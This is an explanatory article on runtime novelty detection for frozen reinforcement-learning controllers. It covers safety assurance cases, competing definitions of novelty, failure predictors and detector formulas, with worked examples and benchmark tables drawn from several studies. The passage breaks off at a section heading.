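# Novelty detection at runtime and the safety assurance of reinforcement learning controllers

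## Learned controllers, runtime monitors and assurance cases

Novelty detection at runtime checks, while a machine is operating, whether its current situation resembles those it was trained on. Researchers have proposed it for machines whose controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill by trial and error. Reinforcement learning has produced programs that move robot hands, steer balloons through the stratosphere and regulate blood glucose. Such a controller issues a command for every input, familiar or not, and a bad command has the same form as a good one. The novelty detector is an added component that raises an alarm when the situation is unlike the training data, so that a simpler controller can take over. How much this improves safety is still unresolved, partly because machine-learning researchers and safety engineers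 have mostly worked on it separately, as Haider, Roscher and colleagues observed in *Can you trust your Agent?* (2024).

### Training a policy and freezing it

Reinforcement learning starts from a description of the task that mathematicians call a Markov decision process. At each time step $t$ the system is in some state $s_t$, for instance a position and a speed. The controller picks an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$, and this step is the transition. Where chance plays a part, a probability distribution $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ describes it. The program also receives a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$, a single number that rates the step. The rule that picks the actions is the policy, written $\pi$, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

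$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k}\, r(s_k, a_k)\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones. Nobody tells the program which action was right, whereas in supervised learning every training example comes with the correct answer. Fraunhofer's *Out-of-distribution detection for reinforcement learning* (2022) treats this as the defining difference between reinforcement learning and supervised learning.

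In *Towards Safety Assurance of Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a February 2023 workshop paper by Schmoeller Roza, Hadwiger and colleagues, for example, a simulated warehouse vehicle with a colour camera has to reach a pallet. The state is an 84-by-84-pixel image plus the coordinates of the vehicle and the goal. The action is a pair of numbers that set the forward speed and the turning speed. The vehicle earns 100 points for reaching the pallet, loses 100 for hitting an obstacle, and loses 10 for running out of time. A conventional path planner supplies a route that ignores obstacles, and the vehicle loses a further 0.1 points at each step on which it departs noticeably from that route. The best policy under these rewards follows the route and leaves it only to avoid obstacles.

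The vehicle is trained in simulation, where it can crash any number of times. Once its record is good enough in both reward and safety, the developers freeze the policy by fixing the numbers inside its neural network, so that it no longer changes once in service. A frozen policy that turns observations into control commands is called a learned controller. The observations are what the sensors deliver, and they can differ from the true state when a sensor is dirty or broken.

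### A failure without a warning

Schmoeller Roza and colleagues trained their vehicle among blue and dark red obstacles, then ran the trained policy among green obstacles of a different shape for 10,000 steps, or about 70 journeys. Some of the journeys ended in a crash. The controller computes two speeds from whatever pixels it receives. It has no output to signal that the input is unlike its training data, so its commands don't distinguish the approach to a green obstacle from an ordinary drive. Haider and colleagues describe this as failing silently.

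To test whether a separate component could supply the missing signal, Schmoeller Roza and colleagues trained another neural network to compress and rebuild 20,000 camera images from the original warehouse. It rebuilt the familiar obstacles clearly but turned the green ones into blurs of the wrong colour and shape. The researchers derived an uncertainty score from how poorly the network rebuilt an image. Very few crash-free journeys had a high score. Several crashes did, but others had a low score. The researchers offer three possible reasons for the low-scoring crashes: the policy may have had weaknesses left over from training, the score may have been inaccurate for those images, or the vehicle may simply have driven into a wall.

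This evidence is encouraging but early. The score came from the last image of each journey, so the experiment links unfamiliar images to crashes but does not show that an alarm would have come early enough to brake. The experiment also covered a very small range of new obstacles and had no backup controller. Finally, an unfamiliar situation is not necessarily dangerous, since a policy may handle an obstacle in a new colour well.

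### Why testing beforehand leaves a gap

Thoroughly testing the frozen controller before deployment works well when the data in training, testing and service all come from one probability distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls this the closed-world assumption. A chess program satisfies it because the board and rules don't change, but a delivery robot on a public street does not.

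Distribution shift occurs when the distribution in service differs from the one in training. Hodge and colleagues list ordinary causes, such as sensor mountings that degrade and start to vibrate, rain or fog beyond what the designers anticipated, and a car designed for American roads being driven in Britain. They add that the training data may contain few examples of a dangerous situation because collecting them was too dangerous. Some shifts persist and push every reading in the same direction. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a smudge on a robot's camera lens, which produces a long run of readings with a systematic error rather than random scatter.

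Testing can miss rare events even without distribution shift. If a dangerous combination of circumstances occurs once in 100,000 journeys, a campaign of 10,000 test journeys has about a 90% chance of missing it, since $0.99999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.905$. Training has the same problem. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) points to states too rare for exploration during training to cover sufficiently. Shift makes the problem worse, because a longer campaign still won't reveal circumstances that the test environment cannot produce.

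Testers should also invent disturbances, such as making a box heavier or setting it moving. But Haider and colleagues, who did this, concede that a disturbance strictly stops being an "unknown unknown" as soon as somebody defines it. There are also too many possible combinations to test, so Schmoeller Roza and colleagues want developers to begin by writing down the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which the system is meant to work and for which the developers claim safety. An ODD for the warehouse vehicle might specify the floor surface, the lighting and the kinds of object in the aisles.

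Test results therefore support a conclusion about the conditions that the testers sampled, and something has to check in service that those conditions still hold. A runtime monitor is any component that checks a system while it operates. It may monitor the distance to the nearest obstacle, for example, or the battery. A novelty detector is a runtime monitor that scores how much the current situation differs from the training data. Much of the literature calls it an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector.

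### The assurance case

Before putting a hazardous machine into service, engineers usually have to persuade a regulator, customer or other party that it is safe enough. They do this with an assurance case, a document that presents a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated context. An assurance case that concerns only safety is called a safety case.

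Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, explain the basic concepts with a canister of high-pressure gas. The pressurized gas is a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm, and a violent rupture is the accident. The manufacturer can lower the risk by using a material that withstands more than the expected pressure and by adding a relief valve. An assurance case for the canister would start with the claim that it is acceptably safe. The context would specify the gas, its temperatures and pressures, and what "acceptably" means. The argument would be that the canister is acceptably safe because its wall is strong enough and its valve works, and burst tests and valve inspections would serve as evidence. Some risk would remain, for instance that the valve jams when the pressure gets too high. The case has to show that this residual risk is tolerable,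 given how probable and how severe the harm is.

A learned controller fits this scheme awkwardly. Traditional safety analysis covers failures of parts, but a vehicle in the warehouse can hit a green obstacle while its camera, motors and software all work as built. Haider and colleagues describe such cases as insufficiencies in the function, meaning that the system has no defect but still does not do what safety requires. Showing that every part is reliable does not address this risk.

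Bragg and Habli sketch a safety argument for reinforcement learning with four supporting claims: the system is in a safe configuration; it can change its configuration safely; if it cannot, it can move safely into a fail-safe state; and that state is itself safe. A fail-safe state is a predefined condition with limited functions, which the system enters when it can no longer do its job safely. The sketch concerns systems that keep learning in service, so changing configuration includes changing their own behaviour. A frozen controller does not change its behaviour in this way, so the remaining claims are that it operates safely in normal use, can move safely into a fail-safe state and is safe once there. Bragg and Habli leave the evidence for each claim to later work.

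They also stress that a case stays valid only as long as its predictions about the system and its surroundings hold. Hodge and colleagues conclude that the system must keep monitoring its safety requirements in service and log any violation that would invalidate the case. A novelty detector can help with this, but it compares current inputs with the training data, whereas the safety claim refers to the ODD, and the two rarely coincide. For example, a rare traffic sign can belong to the ODD and still be nearly absent from the training images.

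### From observation to safe state

A safe response to an unfamiliar situation depends on a chain of seven elements: observation, score, threshold, alarm, switch, fallback and safe state. In the warehouse, the camera would deliver an image of a green obstacle. The detector would turn the image, perhaps together with recent images and commands, into a score $z_t$, where a larger number means stronger evidence of novelty. A score above a threshold that the engineers fixed in advance would raise the alarm. A switch would then transfer control of the motors from the learned controller to a simpler fallback controller, which would brake and keep the vehicle still until a person arrived.

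Runtime assurance is the wider architecture in which a trusted monitor and a fallback controller bound the behaviour of an untrusted controller. The fallback can be simple. Haider and colleagues say that doing nothing is sufficient in some applications, and Nasvytis and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that parks at the roadside. A fallback can be good even if it greatly reduces performance. For example, it is acceptable for a car to slow down in front of something unknown, as long as it does not crash.

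Each link depends on the one before it, but can fail even when the earlier ones succeed. A sound score is of little use with a badly placed threshold. A threshold set too low produces false alarms, and annoyed staff will soon switch off the monitor on a vehicle that keeps stopping unnecessarily. A threshold set too high produces misses, where a needed alarm comes too late to act on or not at all. A correct and timely alarm can still hand control to a fallback that cannot cope. Standing still, for example, is safe in a warehouse aisle but impossible for an aircraft. The handover itself can also be dangerous. Bragg and Habli give the example of a car that should not hand control to the human driver until it has slowed down enough.

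*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports strong detection results in six simulated environments, but cautions that alarms, which can help a system halt or change controllers, cannot guarantee safety. Schmoeller Roza and colleagues had already listed what to do after an alarm as a high-priority question that their work left unanswered.

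### From Bishop's pipelines to controllers that act

The idea of monitoring a neural network's inputs in service goes back at least to *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (Bishop, 1994). Bishop was responding to companies' reluctance to use neural networks when nobody could demonstrate that a trained network would keep giving reliable outputs in routine use. He identified novel inputs, those that differ significantly from the training data, as an important potential source of error. The paper gives a quantitative procedure for assessing novelty, examines how novelty relates to the reliability of the network's output, and demonstrates the procedure on the monitoring of oil flow in multiphase pipelines. Its purpose was validation, which is close to what an assurance case needs today.

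A learned controller's commands help determine its next inputs, so its errors can carry forward, unlike those of a network that only monitors the flow in a pipeline. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a framework for comparing detectors, gives this feedback as the reason why methods from image classification do not transfer directly. A vehicle that turns slightly too late for an unfamiliar obstacle may end up closer to it than it came to anything in training, which makes the next image even less familiar. Even if the surroundings do not change, a policy that explored only part of its environment during training can steer itself into the unexplored part.

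The feedback also changes what a detector has to monitor. With worn brakes, each camera image may look normal, and only the relation between a command and its effect is wrong. When Mittag and colleagues tried eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander, several detected corrupted observations with high accuracy, but delayed observations and altered effects of the controller's actions remained hard to detect. They could test corrupted observations by editing a recording of a normal run, but for altered actions and dynamics they had to run the controller live with the fault in place, because the states it visits depend on how it responds. Editing a recording allows a clean comparison but omits the effect of a real controller acting on the corrupted readings.

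The same loop continues after the fallback controller takes over. Its commands now produce the states that follow, and a detector fitted to the learned controller's trajectories has little basis for judging those states. A score that stays high after the switch may reflect a continuing danger or only the change of controller.

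## What counts as novel to a learned controller

A photograph of a frog is clearly novel to a classifier that sorts photographs into cats and dogs, because the training data contain no class for frogs and every answer the classifier can give is wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) use this example in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, but point out that the boundary is less clear when the class stays the same and only the image changes. When they raised the brightness of test photographs for a classifier with ten classes, its accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80%, 55% and 38% at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. These figures don't show at what point the images become novel.

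As Haider and colleagues note, a learned controller, unlike a classifier, has no list of known classes, and testers usually have no correct command for each input to check it against. For example, two routes around a pallet may be equally good. A single reading may also look ordinary when the sequence does not, as when a box that should lie still has moved a few centimetres since the last reading. Engineers therefore have to define "novel" before they can build a detector, and their definition limits which events the detector can find.

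### Eight definitions of the unknown

The strictest definition treats as unknown any state, transition or episode (one complete attempt at the task) that the controller did not meet in training. Haider and colleagues call this perhaps the most appealing definition for safety, because the developers already know how the controller behaves in every situation that counts as known. But it rules out generalisation. A robot arm whose sensors report positions to a fraction of a millimetre will almost never produce the same readings twice, so a detector using this definition would raise an alarm nearly all the time.

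Haider and colleagues then loosen the definition in seven ways, each counting a situation as known if it is similar enough to something in training. The simplest compares individual states by the numerical distance between them. For an arm that picks up boxes from a table, this detects a box lying closer to the edge than any in training. It can miss a box that is far too heavy, because the box's position and speed look normal until the arm tries to lift it. Even then, each reading may resemble some reading from training.

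Comparing whole trajectories step by step takes order and timing into account, so a box that drifts across the table can stand out even if every position on its way is familiar. But this comparison relies on distance, which is a poor guide to shape. Haider and colleagues draw one path that has the same shape as the training paths but is further away, and another that has an entirely different shape but is close by. By this measure, the second path is more similar to the training paths. The measure also works less well as the number of sensor readings and time steps grows.

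Under a definition based on dynamics, a situation is novel when commands no longer have the effects they had in training. Modelling the whole training process is rarely feasible, so detectors usually use a neural network to predict the next state and treat a large prediction error as novelty. This can catch an unusually heavy box or worn brakes on a vehicle. It tends to miss a box in an unusual starting place, because the box moves there as it would anywhere else. In Haider and colleagues' tests on a simulated arm, single-state distance did better on displaced boxes, and predicted dynamics did slightly better on heavy ones.

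Context covers the case where the process is the same but one of its settings, such as the friction in a robot's joints, has changed. Engineers can represent each such setting as a variable and compare its value with those in training. This would reveal which setting has changed, but only if they had thought to include it.

Semantic similarity depends on what the inputs mean, such as the kinds of object in an image, rather than on the pixels. A detector based on it would ignore a new colour and flag a person standing where a box should be, but it would miss a box of the right kind with the wrong weight. Haider and colleagues know of no universal way to measure semantic similarity.

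Under a definition based on value, two states are similar if the controller can expect similar future reward from them. This definition ignores differences that don't matter to the task, but it can treat unrelated situations as similar because their expected rewards happen to match. The reward is also usually unavailable once the system is in service. Developers could use the controller's learned estimate of future reward instead, but that estimate comes from the same training as the controller and may be wrong in novel situations.

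Similarity can also be judged by task. A robot arm that has learned to pick up boxes and now has to throw them passes through quite different states, although its environment is unchanged. Under a definition based only on the task, throwing the boxes is novel, but a change of environment is not.

Haider and colleagues don't claim that their list is complete, and researchers haven't settled on a vocabulary. Hodge and colleagues, following Nasvytis and colleagues, use "semantic shift" for a change in the dynamics, such as altered tyre friction on a car, and "sensory shift" for a change in the observations alone, such as nightfall.

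### Where unfamiliar situations come from

Haider and colleagues trace unknown situations to three causes. The environment may have changed since training. The controller may have explored only part of its environment, so that some situations are new to it even though the environment is the same. Or it may have learned too little from the situations it encountered, because its neural network was too small or lost earlier skills while acquiring later ones. Haider and colleagues regard poor exploration and insufficient learning as known unknowns, since more work in the training environment could expose both. They focus on changes after training, which they class as unknown unknowns.

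Insufficient learning does not fit well with novelty, because the situation appeared in training but the controller never mastered it. A detector that measures distance from the training data will therefore score the situation as familiar.

Hodge and colleagues at the University of York divide everything a system could encounter into regions. Some lie outside the operational design domain (ODD) and contain, for example, a Chinese traffic sign for a car built for the European market. Inside the ODD, some regions have too little training data, for example for a sign that appears in only a few images. In others, the data were adequate but the model has a gap. For instance, it may never have learned one particular sign because the developers tuned the training for the best overall score. Hodge and colleagues call all of these regions out-of-distribution, which stretches the term, since a badly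 learned sign can be common in the training data.

The causes and the regions don't match one to one. Heavy rain, for example, may be a change since training and still fall within the ODD, if the ODD permits rain and nobody collected data in it. But the regions do call for different checks. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar division for a system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One monitor would check the stated operating conditions, another would compare inputs with the training data, and a third would look for signs that the model itself is going wrong. The paper adds that the training data and the ODD are in theory unrelated, so an input can be familiar and still lie outside the ODD. This would happen in a thick fog landing if the training images included fog and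 the ODD excluded it.

### Novel or familiar, safe or unsafe

Fraunhofer illustrates the difference between novelty and danger with a robot that has learned to stack cubes. If someone replaces one cube with a larger cube or a sphere, a strict camera-based detector would flag either object as new, but only the sphere is beyond the robot's ability. The table adds the two familiar cases and shows what such a detector would do in each. The table assumes that an alarm is needed whenever the controller would otherwise cause harm.

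| | Safe: the controller copes | Unsafe: the controller fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | An ordinary cube, which the robot stacks. No alarm, and none needed. | An ordinary cube in a position the robot practised but never mastered, so that it drops the cube. No alarm: a miss. |
| **Novel** | A larger cube, which the robot stacks as before. Alarm: a false alarm. | A sphere, which rolls off the stack. Alarm, and rightly so. |

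Fraunhofer calls the working assumption behind novelty detection "everything new is dangerous". Under this assumption, a detector checks whether a situation resembles the controller's training, which is easier than determining whether the controller can handle it. The result is an accident without a warning when a situation is familiar but unsafe, and lost service when it is novel but safe. At a brightness factor of 2, for example, a detector that rejected all of Guérin and colleagues' photographs would discard about four correct answers for every error.

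Whether a novel object is dangerous depends on the policy, so it can't be judged from the object alone. Fraunhofer's larger cube is harmless, but when Haider and colleagues doubled a box in each dimension, their trained arm dropped it in 52 of 100 attempts. They conclude that novelty detection is overly sensitive and not very specific as a test for danger.

### Predicting failure instead of novelty

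If the aim is to prevent failures, a monitor could try to predict them directly. Guérin and colleagues argue for this target and define it through the scope of a model $f$, the set of inputs on which its answer equals the correct answer $\Omega(x)$:

$$D_f = \{x \mid f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

An ideal monitor would raise an alarm for every input outside the model's scope $D_f$ and for no other. This scope is specific to each model, and a second network trained on the same data will probably fail on different inputs. Familiarity is only a proxy for being in scope because, as *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out, even the training set often contains examples that the classifier gets wrong.

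Guérin and colleagues tested six monitors on 54 combinations of image data and network. They found that very good novelty-detection scores can give a false impression of safety, and that ranking monitors by those scores does not identify the one that best detects errors. Monitors also improved when the researchers fitted them only to training images the classifier had labelled correctly. The evidence is strong for image classifiers, whose errors are easy to count because every image has a correct label. A controller's individual commands have no such labels, so researchers have to judge whole episodes by how they end.

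Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *SMARLA*, did this for controllers trained by Q-learning. In this form of reinforcement learning the controller estimates, for each state $s$ and each available action $a$, the total future reward $Q(s,a)$, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. The SMARLA monitor uses only these estimates. It sorts each Q-value into a numbered bucket of width $d$:

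$$b_a(s) = \lceil Q(s,a)/d \rceil$$

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Two states count as the same if they have the same bucket number for every action. This is a new use of value-based similarity. In a simulated highway task, this grouping reduced 115,730 states to 136 groups. At each time step, the monitor lists the groups the controller has visited so far in the episode. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, uses this list to estimate the probability that the episode will end in a safety violation. The researchers set the alarm to go off when the upper end of a 95% confidence interval around this probability reached 50%.

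The forest's training data came from running the finished controllers on three standard simulated tasks and labelling every episode as safe or unsafe. The monitor was then tested on 1,000 further episodes per task. A false alarm here is an alarm in an episode that ended without a violation.

| Task and violation | Training episodes (unsafe) | Violations predicted | False alarms | Average steps left after alarm |
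|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole: a cart balancing a pole strays too far from the centre | 2,200 (215) | 99 of 99 | 11 | 104.5 |
| Mountain-Car: a car climbing out of a valley crosses the left border | 2,200 (279) | 132 of 132 | 2 | 74.2 |
| Highway Driving: a car hits another vehicle | 4,000 (222) | 40 of 59 | 46 | 3.1 |

The controllers failed in the tasks they had trained on, so many of these violations probably belong in the familiar-but-unsafe cell, where a novelty detector has little to detect. Some episodes, though, may have begun in positions that training rarely covered. On Cart-Pole and Mountain-Car the monitor predicted every violation many steps ahead. It did worst on Highway Driving, the most realistic of the three tasks. There it missed 19 collisions, raised more false alarms than correct ones, and gave about three steps of warning on average. Zolfagharian and colleagues report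 precision and recall of around 97% for this task, but they weight those figures by class, and 94% of the episodes were safe.

The method also requires a controller that chooses from a short list of actions, which excludes the warehouse vehicle because its speed varies continuously. It needs unsafe episodes too, and a well-trained controller produces fewer of them. Zolfagharian and colleagues name their scarcity as a threat to the monitor's accuracy.

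### Doing without examples of failure

Failed runs are more expensive to collect on a real machine than in a simulator, so several groups have tried to predict failures from successful runs alone. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with learning from both successes and failures, using a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. The policy learned from recorded demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning, but it raises the same monitoring problem. The SAFE monitor learned from the activations inside the policy's neural network during 300 successful and 300 failed runs. The paper's own monitor, the progress probe, learned from the 300 successes only. It estimates from the activations how much of the task remains, and raises an alarm when the arm falls too far behind the average schedule of a successful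 run. FAIL-Detect also learned from successes alone, and flags activations that look anomalous compared with those from successful runs.

Bhardwaj and colleagues scored each monitor by the chance that it rates a failed run higher than a successful one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On 600 simulated runs, the better version of SAFE scored 0.930, the progress probe 0.909 and FAIL-Detect 0.904. They then withheld half of the tasks from the monitors' training. On those tasks, SAFE scored 0.896 and the probe 0.900, but FAIL-Detect dropped to 0.634. The policy had trained on all the tasks, so the withheld ones were new only to the monitors. FAIL-Detect's drop would be expected if it mistook unfamiliar tasks for failing ones, the same error as in the false alarm over the larger cube.

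A failure monitor can therefore be built without examples of failure, but it needs something in their place. The progress probe assumes that a failing robot falls behind schedule. A robot that spills coffee beans while pouring on time violates that assumption, and on a real arm the probe scored only 0.26 on pouring beans. It scored 0.84 on the same task when the researchers withheld that task from its training, so the hardware figures, based on 20 test runs per task, are too unstable to rely on heavily. Testing such a monitor still requires failures. Half of the 600 simulated runs were failures, and the researchers marked by hand when each one went wrong.

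To build a novelty detector, developers need a record of the training data and a definition of similarity, and they can build it before anything has gone wrong. It may flag hazards that nobody imagined, but also many harmless changes. To build a failure predictor, they have to define failure and usually collect a few hundred failed episodes from the controller they intend to deploy. If they retrain the controller, it will fail in different places, so the old episodes may be misleading. The collected failures also have to resemble those that will occur in service, which is hardest to ensure when the environment changes after training.

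Zolfagharian and colleagues encountered a minor case of this limit. Sometimes a controller reached a state whose group had not occurred in any of the monitor's training episodes, so the forest had no input for it. They considered stopping the system when this happened, but chose to ignore such states because they were few and the predictions remained accurate without them. These states could be common in a changed environment. Stopping whenever one appeared would in effect add a novelty detector to the failure predictor.

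## How a detector scores states, actions and transitions

To build a novelty detector, engineers must turn their definition of "novel" into a formula. The formula takes part of the machine's record, such as the current state $s_t$, the transition from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ under the command $a_t$, or the last few seconds of readings, and returns the score $z_t$. Engineers fit the formula to normal runs of the frozen controller. The choice of input matters as much as the formula, because a fault that does not change the input cannot raise the score.

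### Scoring one state at a time

The simplest score is the distance from the current state to the nearest state $s_i$ in the training data:

$$z_t = \min_i \lVert s_t - s_i \rVert$$

This method makes no assumption about the shape of the training data, but the detector has to store all of it, and engineers have to rescale readings that come in different units. Kernel density estimation, a smoother version, places a small bump on every training state, adds the bumps up into an estimated density $\hat{p}$, and uses $-\log \hat{p}(s_t)$ as the score, so a state with few training states nearby scores high. Both methods get worse as the number of readings grows, because the training states are then also far from each other.

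Mahalanobis distance replaces the stored data with two summaries, the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

$$z_t = (s_t-\mu)^{\mathsf{T}}(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(s_t-\mu)$$

The covariance matrix holds how much each reading varies and which readings vary together. The small term $\lambda I$ keeps the calculation stable. With a single reading and no $\lambda I$, the score is the squared number of standard deviations from the mean. With several readings, the score also rises for unusual combinations. If a vehicle's speed and motor current normally rise together, high speed with low current gets a high score even when each value is ordinary. The formula assumes that the training states form one roughly elliptical cloud. This assumption fails for a vehicle that has only driven in two parallel aisles. Its mean position lies in the shelving between them, so the shelving would get the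 lowest score.

The network that Schmoeller Roza and colleagues used for their green obstacles is an autoencoder. It compresses its input with one function, $f$, and rebuilds it with another, $g$, and the rebuilding error gives the score:

$$z_t = \lVert x_t - g(f(x_t)) \rVert^2$$

The input $x_t$ can be a state, an image or a longer stretch of data. The method can miss unfamiliar inputs because a flexible network sometimes reconstructs them well, which keeps their scores low.

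### A normal state reached in an abnormal way

Suppose a warehouse vehicle's state is its speed. In training, the speed averaged 1.0 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s. One time step of full braking lowered it by an average of 0.40 m/s, with a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s. The vehicle is now moving at 1.20 m/s and the controller commands full braking, so the expected next speed is 0.80 m/s. The distance score is the difference between the new speed and the average speed, divided by 0.5 m/s and squared. The dynamics score is the difference between the new speed and the expected speed, divided by 0.05 m/s and squared. The table compares healthy brakes with worn ones.

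| Brakes | Speed before | Speed after | Distance score | Dynamics score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 1.20 m/s | 0.82 m/s | $(−0.18/0.5)^2 = 0.13$ | $(0.02/0.05)^2 = 0.16$ |
| Worn | 1.20 m/s | 1.10 m/s | $(0.10/0.5)^2 = 0.04$ | $(0.30/0.05)^2 = 36$ |

Both speeds are normal for this vehicle. The worn brakes produce a lower distance score because 1.10 m/s is closer to the average. Only the dynamics score indicates the fault, because the vehicle slowed by only a quarter of the amount expected from full braking.

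Engineers can also feed the whole transition into the Mahalanobis formula. That would work here, where braking always removes about the same amount of speed. But a covariance matrix captures only linear relationships, so the method works less well when the effect of a command depends on the situation in a complicated way, as when a robot's foot touches the ground.

### Disagreement and prediction error

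For a real machine, a neural network trained on normal transitions supplies the expected next state. Training several such networks, each on a different random sample of the data, gives an ensemble. One possible score is how far the $M$ predictions spread around their average $\bar{s}_{t+1}$:

$$z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \lVert \hat{s}^{(m)}_{t+1} - \bar{s}_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

The networks in an ensemble tend to agree where training data are plentiful and diverge where they are sparse. Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to a controller's estimates of future reward. Ensembles tended to give more reliable uncertainty estimates than dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep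 Reinforcement Learning*, compared three uncertainty methods and also got the best results from ensembles.

However, this formula does not use the state that actually followed. With worn brakes, every network would predict about 0.80 m/s, and their agreement would keep the score low.

Prediction error closes that gap by comparing the prediction with the outcome. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, did so with a recurrent network, which bases its forecast on the sequence of past states. The method that later studies most often treat as the one to beat is the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model, or PEDM, from Haider, Roscher and colleagues, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. Each network in PEDM outputs a probability distribution over next states. The detector draws $K$ samples from each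 distribution and keeps the smallest error:

$$z_t = \min_{m,k} \lVert s_{t+1} - \hat{s}^{(m,k)}_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

Taking the minimum over the samples makes sense where a command has several normal outcomes. If a ball can bounce left or right, one sample near the actual bounce is enough to keep the score low. A high score is still ambiguous, because some normal transitions are hard to predict.

Prediction error also has trouble with a sensor that is wrong in a steady way. Suppose the brakes are healthy but the speed sensor reads 0.3 m/s too high. A drop from 1.2 to 0.8 m/s now appears as a drop from 1.5 to 1.1 m/s, which is exactly what the model expects after full braking. Nasvytis and colleagues argue that earlier tests hid this problem by adding fresh random noise at every step. They used noise that carries over from one step to the next:

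$$Y_t = \phi\, Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is the new noise at each step, and $\phi$ (for example, 0.95) sets how much of the previous error remains. Some tests added the noise to the observations, and others added it to the state itself. The leading detectors of the time did not reliably detect it in either case.

### Windows and running totals

A smudged lens or a slow leak is easier to detect from a series of readings than from a single one. Windowed detectors take the last $L$ readings, compute statistics such as their mean, slope and autocorrelation (how closely each value follows earlier ones), and compare these with the statistics of normal windows. DEXTER, which Nasvytis and colleagues proposed, computes many statistics for each sensor's readings separately and passes them to an isolation forest, a set of decision trees that split the data at random. An unusual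 input ends up alone after fewer splits than an ordinary one. Windowed detectors depend heavily on the chosen statistics and window length.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, instead keeps a running total of small deviations. It takes a single-step statistic $e_t$, such as the size of the prediction error, and subtracts its normal average $\nu$ and a slack $k$:

$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + e_t - \nu - k), \qquad z_t = g_t$$

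Suppose slight brake wear produces an error of 1.5 standard deviations at each braking step, against a normal average of 0.8, and the slack is 0.2. One such error is unremarkable, but the running total grows by 0.5 at each step and passes 4 on the ninth. With healthy brakes the total shrinks by 0.2 per step on average, so it stays near zero. The method suits lasting faults, because a brief glitch adds only a little to the total, which then falls back toward zero.

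### AUROC and the cost of catching nearly everything

Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of faulty moments that raise an alarm against the share of normal moments that do, at every threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen faulty moment scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

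If four normal moments score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and four faulty ones score 2.5, 5, 6 and 7, the faulty moment scores higher in 14 of the 16 possible pairs of one normal and one faulty moment, so the AUROC is 0.875. Even with an AUROC this high, a threshold low enough to catch the faulty moment at 2.5 also raises an alarm for the normal moments at 3 and 4.

The false-positive rate at 95% detection is the share of normal moments that a detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of faulty moments. In an example with only four faulty moments, reaching 95% means catching all four, and the false-positive rate at that threshold is 50%. A detector whose scores were unrelated to faults would have a rate of about 95%.

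### Eight detectors on a simulated lander

Mittag and colleagues ran their eight detectors on LunarLander, a standard simulated task. The state has eight readings: two for position, two for velocity, the tilt, the turning speed and a contact signal from each leg. At every step the controller fires the left, right or main engine, or none. The researchers trained one controller until it landed reliably and then froze it. They fitted each detector to 30 normal flights and tested it on 20 flights for each of nine faults. Every flight lasted up to 500 steps, and in the test flights the fault began at step 166. They counted an alarm as needed whenever the fault was present, whether or not the lander was in danger.

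The table lists the detector with the highest AUROC for each fault. The last column gives its mean detection delay, the number of steps from the start of the fault to the first alarm. A flight with no alarm counts as a delay of 334 steps, the number left when the fault begins.

| Fault | Best detector by AUROC | AUROC | False-positive rate at 95% detection | Mean delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
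| Random noise on every reading | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.0% | 0.1 |
| Readings drop to zero at random | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.0% | 0.9 |
| Some readings shuffled in time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| All readings shift and spread out | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| Readings arrive late | PEDM | 0.697 | 84.6% | 322.8 |
| Engine repeats an old command | Kernel density | 0.919 | 50.9% | 45.3 |
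| Every movement is too large | PEDM | 0.927 | 17.0% | 297.3 |
| Movements are too large only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 87.6% | 334.0 |
| Movements grow gradually over 200 steps | PEDM | 0.869 | 48.7% | 326.1 |

The pattern mostly follows from the formulas. Late readings are ordinary states that no longer fit the latest command, so a distance score stays low. The result for the stuck engine is less obvious. A density score detects this fault best because the lander soon drifts into unusual positions and speeds. The score reflects the consequences of the fault and would not help identify its cause.

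Detection depends on the size of a fault as well as its type. When the researchers made every movement 1.15 times its normal size, PEDM's AUROC was 0.608. It reached the 0.927 in the table only when movements were 2.2 times their normal size.

### Ranking well and alarming late
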